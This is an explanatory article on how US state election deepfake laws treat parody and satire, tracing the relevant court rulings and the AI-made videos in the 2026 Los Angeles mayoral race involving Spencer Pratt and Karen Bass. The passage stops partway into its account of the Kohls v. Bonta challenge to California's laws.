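# AI parody campaign ads in 2026 and satire exemptions in state deepfake laws

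## How state deepfake laws work and how US law protects parody

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording in which artificial intelligence makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. Texas and California passed the first US laws against deepfakes in election campaigns in 2019, and most other states with such laws adopted them in 2024 or later. Legislators were mainly worried about covert fraud. In January 2024, Democrats in New Hampshire received robocalls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Prosecutors charged the man responsible with 26 crimes, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) describes the calls as a catalyst for legislation in many states.

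Many of the AI videos in the 2026 campaigns are nothing like those calls. The examples in the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* include videos of Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, saving the city as Batman. Hardly anyone would mistake that for news footage. Other fabrications are harder to classify because some viewers take them as jokes and others as evidence. So the laws leave candidates, prosecutors and judges to work out when a fabricated video of a politician is a joke and who decides.

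### The parts of an election deepfake law

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, is a convenient specimen because it has nearly all the usual parts. A federal judge, Shanlyn Park, struck it down in January 2026 and quoted it at length in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026). The Act governs "materially deceptive media", a common statutory term for fabricated audio, images or video. Media fall under it only if they meet four conditions:

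- they are an advertisement for or against a candidate or ballot question;
- they depict a person in speech or conduct that did not happen;
- they would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that it did happen;
- their maker used AI or other digital technology.

Other states define the covered media differently. Among the 18 laws that Larkin compared, seven use "synthetic media", six "materially deceptive media" and three "deepfake". Texas covers only video, while Idaho and Wisconsin cover video and audio but not still images. The laws also differ in which messages they cover. Hawaii's law reached only political advertisements, while Oregon's reaches any campaign communication. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, uses these two laws to mark the narrow and broad ends of the range.

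A law also specifies a mental state, meaning what the distributor must have known or intended. Hawaii required recklessness about the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people vote. California's 2019 law required "actual malice", a legal term for knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Texas requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and its definition adds an intent to deceive. In Utah an intent to influence voting is enough, and almost anyone who runs a campaign ad has that intent. The choice matters to satirists because they know their material is false, so a test of knowledge does not protect them, though a test of intent to deceive might.

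Many of the laws apply only during an election window, a set period before (and sometimes after) a vote. The most common length is 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a survey by a firm that tracks state bills. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 before a primary and 90 before a general election. Hawaii's window ran from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year to the general election. California's 2024 law, AB 2839, applied from 120 days before an election and, for some content, until 60 days after it. Goldberg calculated that a general election followed by a special election and its primary would keep that law in force for nearly a year, and recommended 60 days instead.

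Sixteen of Larkin's 18 laws require a disclaimer, a notice that someone made or altered the media with AI or other digital tools. In most states the disclaimer is a safe harbour, meaning the fabricated ad may run as long as it carries the notice. The formatting rules can be detailed. In Hawaii, the notice on a video had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text, and anyone who edited existing footage had to cite the original. New Hampshire requires a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio recording and, if the recording is longer than two minutes, at least every two minutes in between. Colorado also requires the notice in the file's metadata, along with the name of the AI tool and the date and time of creation.

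Hawaii's law exempted broadcasters and cable operators that had no part in making the media, and online services that did not know the content was deceptive. Most states also exempt news coverage, according to the review of statutes in *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026). States that exempt satire usually list it with these other exemptions.

Indiana lets only the affected candidate complain. Hawaii gave the right to seek a court order to the attorney general, the campaign spending commission, county prosecutors, the person depicted, any candidate likely to suffer injury, and any organisation representing voters who were likely to be deceived. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Fourteen of the 18 laws in Larkin's comparison allow an injunction, which in this context is a court order to take the material down. Injunctions are attractive because they are fast,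 but their speed is also a weakness. Goldberg points out that a campaign will ask for the order around the day it sues, before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and must then either wait for proof or put up with the harm.

Penalties vary widely by state. Michigan fines a first violation of its ad-labelling law up to $250 and later ones up to $1,000. In Texas an offender faces up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, and in Minnesota a second conviction within five years can bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Larkin found no apparent prosecution under any of these laws during the 2024 elections and called them largely symbolic. The threat of prosecution can still discourage people from posting. US courts let speakers challenge a law before anyone enforces it if their fear of enforcement is well founded.

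### How many states have one, and what federal law adds

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures, which does research for state lawmakers, counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Twenty-eight required disclosure. The other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited some deepfakes even when labelled, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026).

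Other 2026 counts range from 29 to 33, partly because they differ in date and in what they include. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) gives a count of 29, also from the NCSL, that covers only laws in effect and so leaves out California and Hawaii, where courts had permanently stopped enforcement. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's count of 30 as of 13 May, before Louisiana enacted its law on campaign ads. In July, Ryan (2026) reported 33 for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, including laws in Massachusetts and Hawaii that were no longer in effect. By 21 October, Public Citizen's *Tracker* also listed 33 states that had enacted laws, including Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025.

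Sources also disagree about which states ban deepfakes outright. MultiState adds Oregon to the three states on the NCSL's list. But *Deepfakes in Elections*, a presentation by NCSL staff members Underhill and Kuckuk, puts Oregon with the states that require disclosure, and so does Larkin's comparison.

No federal statute specifically regulated AI in campaign ads as of June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and Axios reported in August that Congress had still set no baseline standard. House Democrats were then planning to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won back the House, so the gap appears to remain in December 2026. The Take It Down Act, which Axios calls Congress' first law on AI deepfakes, deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not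 to write a new rule on AI because, in its view, an existing ban on candidates fraudulently posing as speaking for an opponent applies whatever technology they use. That ban covers some impersonation but not fabricated video in general, and it doesn't require a label.

### Four ways a law can treat parody

Parody mocks by imitating its target, while satire criticises through ridicule or exaggeration. Most state laws that protect parody and satire mention both without defining either. The laws differ in the conditions that a joke must meet to be exempt.

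The most generous approach is an unconditional exemption. Stewart and Littau cite Michigan's ad-labelling law, which exempts "satire and parody" without requiring a label, and New Mexico has a similar clause. The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* identifies another in a Rhode Island bill, which became law in July 2025. A failed Georgia bill went further and would have exempted all "activities protected by the First Amendment". Stewart and Littau call that provision circular, since the First Amendment already protects much or all of the speech the bill covered. Even with an unconditional exemption, a judge must decide whether a video qualifies if the creator and the candidate disagree.

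California's AB 2839 exempted satire and parody if they carried a notice that they had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody, in type no smaller than the largest other text on screen. This requirement avoided most disputes about whether a video was a joke, but creators had to announce the joke in advance.

Minnesota's deepfake law has no satire exemption and relies instead on a reasonable-viewer test. It covers only a deepfake "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something that happened. Under that wording, a crude cartoon of a governor is outside the law whether or not it has a label. Thirteen of the 18 laws in Larkin's comparison have a similar test.

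Texas's 2019 law has neither a parody exemption nor a reasonable-viewer test. It defines a deepfake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to depict a real person doing something "that did not occur in reality". Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticised Texas and Minnesota for failing to exempt parody. A comedian charged under the Texas law can still argue in criminal court that they did not intend to deceive anyone.

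There appears to be no published count of how many states fall into each group, and one would be hard to make because the treatments overlap. California's definition, for example, also had a reasonable-person test. In a state with both that test and a satire exemption, the exemption matters only for satire realistic enough to fool someone, since the definition already excludes unbelievable satire. MultiState's reassurance that most laws leave out "obvious" parody is therefore of limited use, because the disputes are about parody that is not obvious to everyone.

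Hawaii's deepfake law did not exempt satire, but California's did if the satire was labeled. Wiley Rein is therefore wrong about California when it attributes both laws' defeats in court to a failure to exempt satire.

### What the Supreme Court has held about parody and falsehood

The leading case on parody is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In November 1983, *Hustler* printed a mock ad for Campari liqueur in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Falwell sued, and the jury rejected his libel claim, finding that no one could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts. But it awarded him $100,000 in compensatory damages for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each of two defendants.

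The Supreme Court threw out the award without dissent. It held that a public figure cannot recover for emotional distress caused by a publication like this one without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell's lawyers had argued that the ad was too outrageous to compare with ordinary political cartoons. Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that it compared poorly with them, but doubted that any principled standard could separate the two. He wrote that an "outrageousness" standard would let jurors impose liability based on their own tastes.

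The ad in *Hustler* carried a label, "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", in small print at the foot of the page. The Court mentioned the label when describing the ad, but it based its legal conclusion on a jury's finding, made after a trial, that readers could not have believed the content. *Hustler* therefore gives strong protection to parody that no reasonable person would take as fact. It gives much less guidance on a deepfake parody with a cloned voice and a photographic face, which a fair number of people might believe.

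*United States v. Alvarez* (2012), available on FindLaw, is the more useful case for that kind of video. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He was lying, and the federal Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime. The Court struck down the Act six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, listed the traditional categories of speech that government may restrict for its content, such as defamation, fraud and incitement, and found no general exception for false statements. He thought the government had to show why replying with true speech would not be enough. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed on the result but applied a more lenient test. He suggested that a narrower statute might survive if it required proof of specific harm or covered settings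 where lies are likely to do harm.

Supporters of deepfake laws can find some encouragement in that concurrence. Lies can do harm in an election, and Kennedy's faith that replies can correct them is harder to share when a convincing video appears the weekend before a vote. Supporters can also cite *Hustler* itself, which says that false statements of fact cause reputational damage that counterspeech cannot easily repair, "however persuasive or effective". The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whom Stewart and Littau quote, wrote in 2019 that *Alvarez* ruled out a sweeping ban but left considerable room for carefully tailored ones. They were more doubtful about criminal penalties for election deepfakes, which would do little to deter foreign intelligence services.

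But Breyer also warned that prosecuting political falsehoods is especially dangerous because it can change an election result. Lower courts have taken the warning seriously. Stewart and Littau describe three rulings from 2014 to 2016 that struck down older laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota, Massachusetts and Ohio. In the Massachusetts case, a candidate sought criminal charges over an opponent's brochures two weeks before the election and suggested at a press conference that the opponent could go to jail. The courts recognized that such a complaint does its damage when someone files it, whatever a judge decides months later. A complaint about a parody video could do the same damage. These cases were about words, though, and a state can fairly argue that a fabricated recording is harder to rebut than a misleading leaflet.

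*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) often comes up in discussions of parody, but it is a copyright case and of limited use here. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a mocking version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the Supreme Court considered whether this could be fair use. It reasoned that parody has to imitate its target to make its point, so it has some claim to copy from that target. Satire can make its point without borrowing, so it needs another justification for doing so. On that reasoning, a video that uses Batman to comment on a city rather than Batman has a weaker claim to copy from the films. This distinction matters in a copyright dispute between the video's maker and the film studio. It seldom matters under election deepfake laws, which protect voters and candidates, because those that exempt parody generally exempt satire on the same terms.

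### Strict scrutiny, compelled speech and vagueness

When a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, courts treat it as content-based and presume it invalid. To overcome that presumption, the state must satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law uses the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. A law about depictions of candidates is content-based almost by definition, and Hawaii conceded in court that Act 191 regulated speech by subject matter.

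States usually meet the first half of the test. Courts have long accepted that protecting voters from confusion and preserving the integrity of elections are compelling interests, and Judge Park agreed in Hawaii's case. States have more difficulty with the second half, which requires them to show that restricting speech is necessary. They must explain why existing laws on defamation and fraud, or public correction of the fake, would not be enough. A shorter window, a stricter mental state requirement, a requirement of real harm and an exemption for satire all make a law narrower and easier to defend, but they also let more deceptive material through.

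Disclaimers raise the separate problem of compelled speech, which means requiring speakers to carry words they did not choose. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by corporations and unions but viewed disclaimer and disclosure rules much more favourably, because they do not prevent anyone from speaking. Stewart and Littau conclude that disclosure may be the most constitutionally secure part of the state deepfake laws, so long as it is no more burdensome than necessary. However, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states including California, Hawaii and Montana, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that even a pure transparency measure must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

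Stewart and Littau's argument is convincing for an ordinary attack ad, where a line of text about AI is a small burden on the advertiser. It is weaker for parody, because a deadpan joke depends on viewers realizing for themselves that it is one, and a notice in the largest type on screen gives that away.

The remaining objection is vagueness. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell in advance what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. Loose wording also invites viewpoint discrimination, or treating speech differently according to the opinion it expresses. Judge Park saw that danger in Hawaii's law because it punished a mere risk of harm. Fox News quotes her objection to an assessment "based solely on the value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency". An undefined satire exemption can create a similar problem,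 because it may do little for a creator who has to guess whether a prosecutor will recognize the work as satire.

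## Los Angeles: Spencer Pratt as Batman

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan primary for mayor on 2 June 2026. Karen Bass, the Democratic incumbent, faced challenges from Nithya Raman, a city council member to her left, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican who had played the villain on the MTV reality show *The Hills*. Pratt announced his run on the first anniversary of the Palisades fire, which had destroyed his home and thousands of others (Cooper, *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran*, 2026).

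In May, Pratt's supporters released a series of AI videos that cast him as a film hero. The videos raised the question of who, under California law, has to label an AI ad when a supporter makes it and the candidate shares it.

### The videos and their makers

The Batman video appeared on X on Tuesday, 5 May. It lasts 99 seconds and borrows from the mob trials in the film *The Dark Knight Rises*, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. In the video, Los Angeles is in flames. In a ballroom, Governor Gavin Newsom eats cake in an aristocrat's wig, former vice president Kamala Harris drinks from a bottle of liquor, and Bass presides in the Joker's make-up. Residents plead for help with homelessness and rebuilding after the fires. Raman is a puppet, and a robed figure wearing the letters "DSA", for the Democratic Socialists of America, works her strings.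 Then Pratt arrives dressed as Batman, a boy with him throws a tomato at Bass, and a food fight breaks out.

In the Star Wars version, Pratt is Luke Skywalker and speeds through the city to save it. Newsom is Emperor Palpatine and Bass is Darth Vader. He complains to her that she did not finish burning down Los Angeles in her first term, and she answers that only someone telling the truth can stop them. The makers of these videos used AI to clone politicians' faces and voices, so the characters are recognizable even in costume.

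Charles (Charlie) Curran, a filmmaker who founded the Los Angeles company Menace Studio, made the best-known videos. He told The Free Press that he uses Seedance, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Another supporter reworked the film *Downfall* with Bass as Hitler, and a group called Latinos for Spencer Pratt showed Pratt wheeling Bass away with the rubbish, a pun on her name and the Spanish word *basura*. TIME (2026) also describes a version of *A Christmas Carol* and a video in which four women confess to one another after a Pilates class that they are voting for Pratt.

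Pratt reposted many of Curran's videos on his own accounts. His campaign maintained that it had not commissioned the Batman video. In a CNN interview, he said that outside supporters made many of the clips and suggested that he reposts many such clips without checking each one closely. The fullest account of the dispute, the Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026), reports that the campaign did not directly answer questions about whether it had coordinated any videos with their creators. Curran declined an interview. CBS News noted in *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* that he had not publicly disclosed who financed the Batman video.

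There is no public evidence that the campaign paid for or directed the AI videos, but the people who could rule it out have not fully done so. *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, says that the campaign did use freelance "clippers" to cut short extracts of Pratt for social media. This is a common practice, and the report does not connect it to Curran.

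### Violence, film jobs and the defence of satire

Bass told CNN that the videos' violent turn was "very scary". She argued that hateful messages can provoke unstable people and endanger others, citing the scene in which residents pelt her with tomatoes. Pratt called the complaint "the funniest thing I've ever heard". Women's March Action, which had endorsed Bass, announced a press conference to condemn what it regarded as racist, misogynistic and violent tactics against the city's first woman mayor.

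Raman objected to the technology itself. She said that AI was devastating Hollywood jobs while Pratt promoted it, and that working film and television professionals made her own campaign's videos. Meghan Daum, a former Los Angeles Times columnist who had endorsed Pratt, thought the use of AI could put off voters in a city where so many film workers had lost jobs to it.

Election deepfake laws would do little about either complaint. Labelling the tomato scene as AI-generated would not make it less violent or restore any film jobs. A court would also be unlikely to punish the video for being hateful, since the Supreme Court refused in *Hustler* to let juries penalise parody for being outrageous. Bass came closer to the purpose of these laws when she called the ads "absolutely 150% fiction", but the makers of the Batman video hardly presented it as real.

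The videos' defenders argued that viewers could tell they weren't real. Mindy Romero, who founded the Center for Inclusive Democracy, joked to CBS News that "as far as we know, Spencer Pratt is not Batman". Karen North, who studies digital media at the University of Southern California, distinguished creative AI ads from deepfakes meant to fool people, and said that viewers generally recognise the Pratt videos as exaggerated satire. Republican strategists Tab Berg and Matt Klink defended the videos on similar grounds.

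Berg and Klink were less consistent about what should be out of bounds. Berg's example of real danger was changing the words of elected officials. Klink told the Los Angeles Times, in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, that campaigns obviously should not run AI ads in which people say things they never said, and that they should disclose the use of AI. But Bass and Newsom say many things in the Star Wars video that they never said. If that video is acceptable, the objection to a fabricated quotation must depend on whether people might believe it, and it is hard to see how Darth Vader's lines could mislead anyone about Bass.

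A more awkward Curran video, which Pratt also reshared, shows Bass without a film villain's costume. She walks down a street as the city burns and then past a homeless encampment while talking about her accomplishments. Most of the joke depends on viewers knowing that Bass would never talk that way in front of a fire. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist at California State University, Long Beach, found the video "over the top" and "shot like a satire", but on whether disclosure laws should apply to it, he said that the law was "not there yet".

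### AB 2355 and the candidate's repost

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), usually called AB 2355, has required labels on some AI campaign ads since 1 January 2025. A campaign committee that "creates, originally publishes, or originally distributes" a covered ad must include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence."

The labeling duty applies only to committees, which in California campaign law are, roughly, people or groups that raise or spend political money above certain amounts. A candidate's campaign has a committee. As far as anyone has shown, Curran was acting as an individual, so he could create and post the Batman video without a label.

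The law applies to Pratt's campaign but probably doesn't cover a repost. Curran's post was the original publication, and a candidate who shares it afterwards is distributing something that is already public. To count the repost, the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces the law, would have to ignore the word "originally" in the statute. In *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (2026), agency lawyers Bainbridge and Norton also describe AB 2355 as covering only paid political ads. *California Regulations § 18450.1 Definitions. Advertisement Disclosure* lists video on social media among the forms an advertisement can take, so appearing there does not by itself exempt the video.

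The answer could change if a campaign paid a filmmaker for a video, or asked for it and arranged its release. The Commission could then argue that the campaign's committee had created or originally distributed the video, no matter which account posted it first. A wealthy backer who financed such a video might also qualify as a committee. The unanswered questions about Curran's funding therefore matter legally as well as politically.

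Wendy Carrillo, the former assemblymember who wrote AB 2355, said the claimed exemption for third-party videos reshared by a candidate is a loophole that the state should close. She supported Bass in the race. She said people who can easily make content for campaigns can also learn what the law requires, and that the burden is small because "it just requires a disclaimer".

Her original bill would have closed most of the gap. The February 2024 version applied to "a person, political committee, or other entity" (Assembly Committee on Elections, *AB 2355*, 2024) and let any registered voter ask a court to stop an unlabelled ad (California Legislature, *CA AB2355*). The final law does not cover individuals and leaves enforcement to the Commission.

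Those cuts have a legal advantage. Bainbridge and Norton presume that AB 2355 has escaped the kind of lawsuit that defeated two broader 2024 California deepfake laws because it covers much less speech, bans none of it and puts no liability on platforms. Chris Micheli, a Sacramento lobbyist, told the Southern California News Group, in a story the Miami Herald carried, that it is harder to regulate an individual's speech than a candidate's. Carrillo's fix would therefore risk the part of California's system that has caused the least constitutional trouble. A less risky fix would put no duty on Curran and require a campaign to add the label when it reposts a realistic AI video, since the candidate is already subject to advertising rules and chooses what to share.

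The loophole made little difference to the Batman video in May, though. AB 2355 covers wholly AI-made media only if they "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic", and a 99-second film in which Batman overthrows the mayor clearly wouldn't. Pratt's own committee could probably have made and posted it without a label. The loophole matters more for the video of Bass walking through the fire, and it would matter a great deal for a supporter's convincing fake of a candidate taking a bribe.

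### What the Commission has said, asked for and done

The Commission can ask a court to order compliance with AB 2355 or seek a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, but a missing label is not a crime. In January 2026 the agency requested $360,000 for the next financial year and slightly less each year after that. The budget proposal, Wang's *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimer for Campaign Advertisements* (2026), includes one and a half new posts and $100,000 a year for software that detects AI-generated content. The agency expected many complaints in the election year and many disputes, perhaps in court, over what a reasonable person would take for authentic. Lawmakers funded new posts under the proposal in the 2026–27 budget, according to Wang's *2026 Budget Act* (2026).

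Everyone agreed that AI had made the Batman video. People disputed who had published it and whether it could fool anyone, and detection software can't settle either question.

By the time the video spread, the Commission had received allegations about AI in political ads but had issued no formal violations, CBS News reported. Some of those complaints concerned campaign ads with AI-altered images that lacked the notice. These complaints prompted the agency's lawyers to propose a clarifying rule in April, a month before the Batman video, as Bainbridge and Norton explain in *Prenotice Discussion, Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (2026). Commission staff later asked ethics officials in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego for comments, and the officials generally said they had not yet had specific problems with AI labels.

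The Fair Political Practices Commission approved the rule on 20 August by four votes to none. The text, the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), treats AI media as apparently authentic or misleading, and so in need of a label, if they do any of the following:

- depict an identifiable person saying or doing something that the person did not say or do;
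- contain a realistic depiction of something that did not exist or happen as shown;
- present an identifiable person's appearance or voice in a way that differs materially from the unaltered media.

The rule has no exemption for satire or parody, so it exempts humorous ads only indirectly. A committee does not have to label visual media merely because AI made them if they are "obviously an animation or a cartoon".

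Taken literally, this would cover the Batman video if a committee published it. Bass is identifiable under the Joker's make-up, she never presided over that ballroom, and the video looks like a film rather than a cartoon. An earlier draft, the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, would have been less likely to cover it. The draft's clause on altered media required that the media "realistically depicts" a person saying or doing something, while the final version applies that condition only to invented things and events.

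A campaign that received a complaint would have a good defense, because AB 2355 still requires the label only on media that would fool or mislead a reasonable person, and an agency's interpretation should not reach further than the statute. Minutes of the August meeting record a similar view from the Commission's chair, Adam Silver, who thinks the legislative history strongly suggests that the law focuses on deceptive uses of AI (Fair Political Practices Commission, 2026).

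None of the agency's own examples involves comedy, either. In Norton's slide presentation *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, an imitation of a candidate's voice admitting to five votes for higher taxes needs a label. So does a photograph of a rally in which AI has rewritten the supporters' signs. A generic AI classroom in an ad for school bonds does not need one, but a picture of the state Capitol on fire would raise the question of a label if the ad presented it as an actual event. The Batman video shows a burning Hollywood sign but does not present the fire as an actual event. None of the examples covers a joke about a recognisable politician in a realistic style, which the Pratt videos had made familiar by then.

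Silver also warned in Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2026) that the public might disregard the notice if every ad with a trace of AI carried it. That is a good reason to read the new rule narrowly, because a label on a video of Batman gives viewers no new information and makes the next label easier to ignore.

The Commission has looked harder at hidden payments. In May it confirmed an investigation into whether Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had failed to disclose payments for social media content, according to ABC 10's *Democratic candidate Steyer faces FPPC scrutiny*. Silver said existing law gave the agency very limited power because it could pursue a committee only for failing to tell influencers about the disclosure rules. Assemblymember Marc Berman's bill, AB 1130, would make both campaigns and paid influencers liable for missing disclosures. It would apply to a filmmaker whom a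 campaign secretly paid, but an unpaid fan could still post without a label.

### AB 972 and the exemption for satire

California's other relevant law takes nearly the opposite approach. It is the state's 2019 deepfake law, section 20010 of the Elections Code, usually called AB 972 after a 2022 act that extended it. It applies to any "person, committee … or other entity" that distributes the media. The distribution doesn't have to be original, so both Curran's post and Pratt's repost could count.

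The law applies within 60 days of an election, so for the June primary it applied from 3 April. It protects candidates on the ballot. Bass and Raman could therefore complain about their own portrayals, but the scenes of Newsom and Harris in the ballroom would not support a claim, since neither was running for mayor.

A complaint by Bass would then depend on whether the video was "materially deceptive". Under the statute, a video must both look authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a fundamentally different impression from "the unaltered, original version". The Batman video does not meet the first condition. The second suits doctored footage better than wholly generated video, which has no original, and a judge might have to stretch the wording to cover the most convincing fakes.

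If a video met those tests, Bass would still have to show actual malice and an intent either to injure her reputation or to deceive voters. Both would be fairly easy to show in a case like this, because someone who puts Bass in a burning street knows that the scene is false, and a hostile campaign video is usually meant to hurt its target's reputation. The distributor could avoid liability by displaying the notice "This video has been manipulated" throughout the video, in type at least as large as any other text.

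Section 20010 "does not apply" to materially deceptive media that constitute satire or parody, so they don't need the notice. The section defines neither term, and its exemption is unconditional, unlike the one in AB 2839. The Batman and Star Wars videos would almost certainly qualify, and there is a strong case that the more realistic video of Bass in the fire would too.

Only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue under the section, and she must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The court may make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Neither Bass nor Raman appears to have sued, and a lawyer would probably have advised against it on these facts.

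Section 20010 was due to expire on 1 January 2027, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which Newsom signed on 19 September, keeps it in force until 1 January 2031. Legislators had rewritten an unrelated bill to add the extension on 9 June, a week after the primary. According to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026), the Senate passed it by 30 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 63 to 14. When the section lapses, an older rule about photographs with a candidate's image superimposed on them, which has no satire exemption, is due to return.

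Berman, who wrote both the 2019 law and the extension, called it "the floor" at an August hearing (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections*, 2026). He wanted Congress to do more because states are limited in what they can do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 686* (2026), found no reason to think that the court ruling against AB 2839 endangered the older section. That seems reasonable, because the older section has a shorter election window, requires malice and broadly protects satire. But it doesn't define satire, so it would still face a serious challenge if someone tried to use it against a video that its maker called a joke.

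### The fake Bass attack ad

On 13 May, Pratt posted a different kind of AI video on X, made to look like an attack ad against him by the Bass campaign. His caption kept up the pretence: "Karen Bass got FOMO. These AI attack ads are crazy desperate."

The Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt trolls Karen Bass with fake attack ad* (2026) describes the ad's scenes. In one, a mother jogging with her baby flees two men in a park. She complains that running from drug addicts is her only exercise, so if Pratt plans to remove them, he must want her to be fat. In another, a father surrounded by flames asks why anyone would vote for change when everything is fine, then orders his crying daughter to smile. The ad ends with the slogan "Don't take the bait, stay the course with Bass."

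This is parody in the strict sense, and its target is campaign advertising. Anyone who hears the mother's first lines should realise that Bass did not approve them, but the clues are only in the script. A person who scrolled past with the sound off, or who saw a copy without Pratt's name, might think that Bass had released a strange AI ad. Daum supported Pratt but worried about whether this kind of video was legal, and her concern is easier to understand here than with the Batman video.

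California's laws are a poor fit for the ad. Section 20010 covers a false recording of "a candidate's appearance, speech, or conduct", but the scenes the Washington Examiner describes feature invented residents rather than Bass. She could argue that an ad in her name counts as her speech, but that would stretch the text. Even if a court accepted the argument, Pratt could claim the satire exemption.

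AB 2355 poses more of a problem for Pratt here. He shared the Batman video after Curran had published it, but he posted this ad himself, and the Washington Examiner names no other maker. If he was the first to publish it and his committee paid for it, he could no longer rely on the word "originally". The law's application would then depend on whether the ad looked "authentic" to a reasonable person. It surely didn't if that means a genuine recording of a family in a fire, but if it means a genuine Bass ad, some people might have been fooled for at least a few seconds.

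The Commission's August rule, which came too late for the primary, does not resolve this. It covers false depictions of identifiable people or realistic events, and the mother in the park is not an identifiable person. The flames might count as a realistic depiction of something that never happened. But the ad could mislead voters about who sponsored it, and the rule does not mention that. The federal ban on posing as an opponent's spokesman comes closer to covering this tactic, but it applies to candidates for federal office, not to a race for mayor.

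### Views and votes

The Batman video had more than 5 million views on X by 4 June, and the Pilates video had nearly 2 million, according to TIME. Pratt's most-watched ad used no AI. It shows him outside Bass's official residence and Raman's home, and then the Airstream trailer on the burnt lot where his house had been. It passed 14 million views in May, more than any AI video he had shared on his X account had drawn there by then.

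Those counts are weak evidence about voters in Los Angeles, a city of about 3.8 million people, because many of the viewers must have lived elsewhere. Elon Musk, who owns X and has about 240 million followers there, repeatedly reshared and replied to Pratt's posts, and national conservative commentators spread them further.

Pratt finished third. *Nithya Raman Overtakes Spencer Pratt in L.A. Mayoral Race* reports that the Associated Press called second place for Raman, who advanced to the November runoff against Bass. Crediting the videos with Pratt's rise or blaming them for his defeat would be a mistake, because both have other possible explanations. Observers thought he did unexpectedly well in a televised debate on 6 May, the day after the Batman video appeared, and he was running as a Republican in a city where registered Democrats outnumber Republicans three to one.

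## California: the Kamala Harris parody and the label on satire

The Pratt videos do not seem to have led to any lawsuits, but an earlier AI parody did. In July 2024 a video-maker made a mock campaign ad using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Within two months California had a law requiring satirists to label realistic fakes, and the video-maker had sued to block it. The two sides in *Kohls v. Bonta* argued at length about whether labeling a parody ruins its humor.

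### The video and the two bills

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, and in 2024 he had about 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube. On 26 July 2024 he posted a reworked version of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad to both sites, under the title "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". He mixed real recordings of her speeches with an AI imitation of her voice. The fake Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet".

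Elon Musk shared the video the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. He did not mention that the video was a parody or had been altered. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal".

On 17 September, Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute the deepfakes and took effect immediately. AB 2655 applied to large online platforms and was due to take effect in January. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, filed his suit within minutes of the signing, according to its case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The defendants were California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and its secretary of state, Shirley Weber. Ten days later, Kohls also joined a suit against Minnesota's deepfake law.

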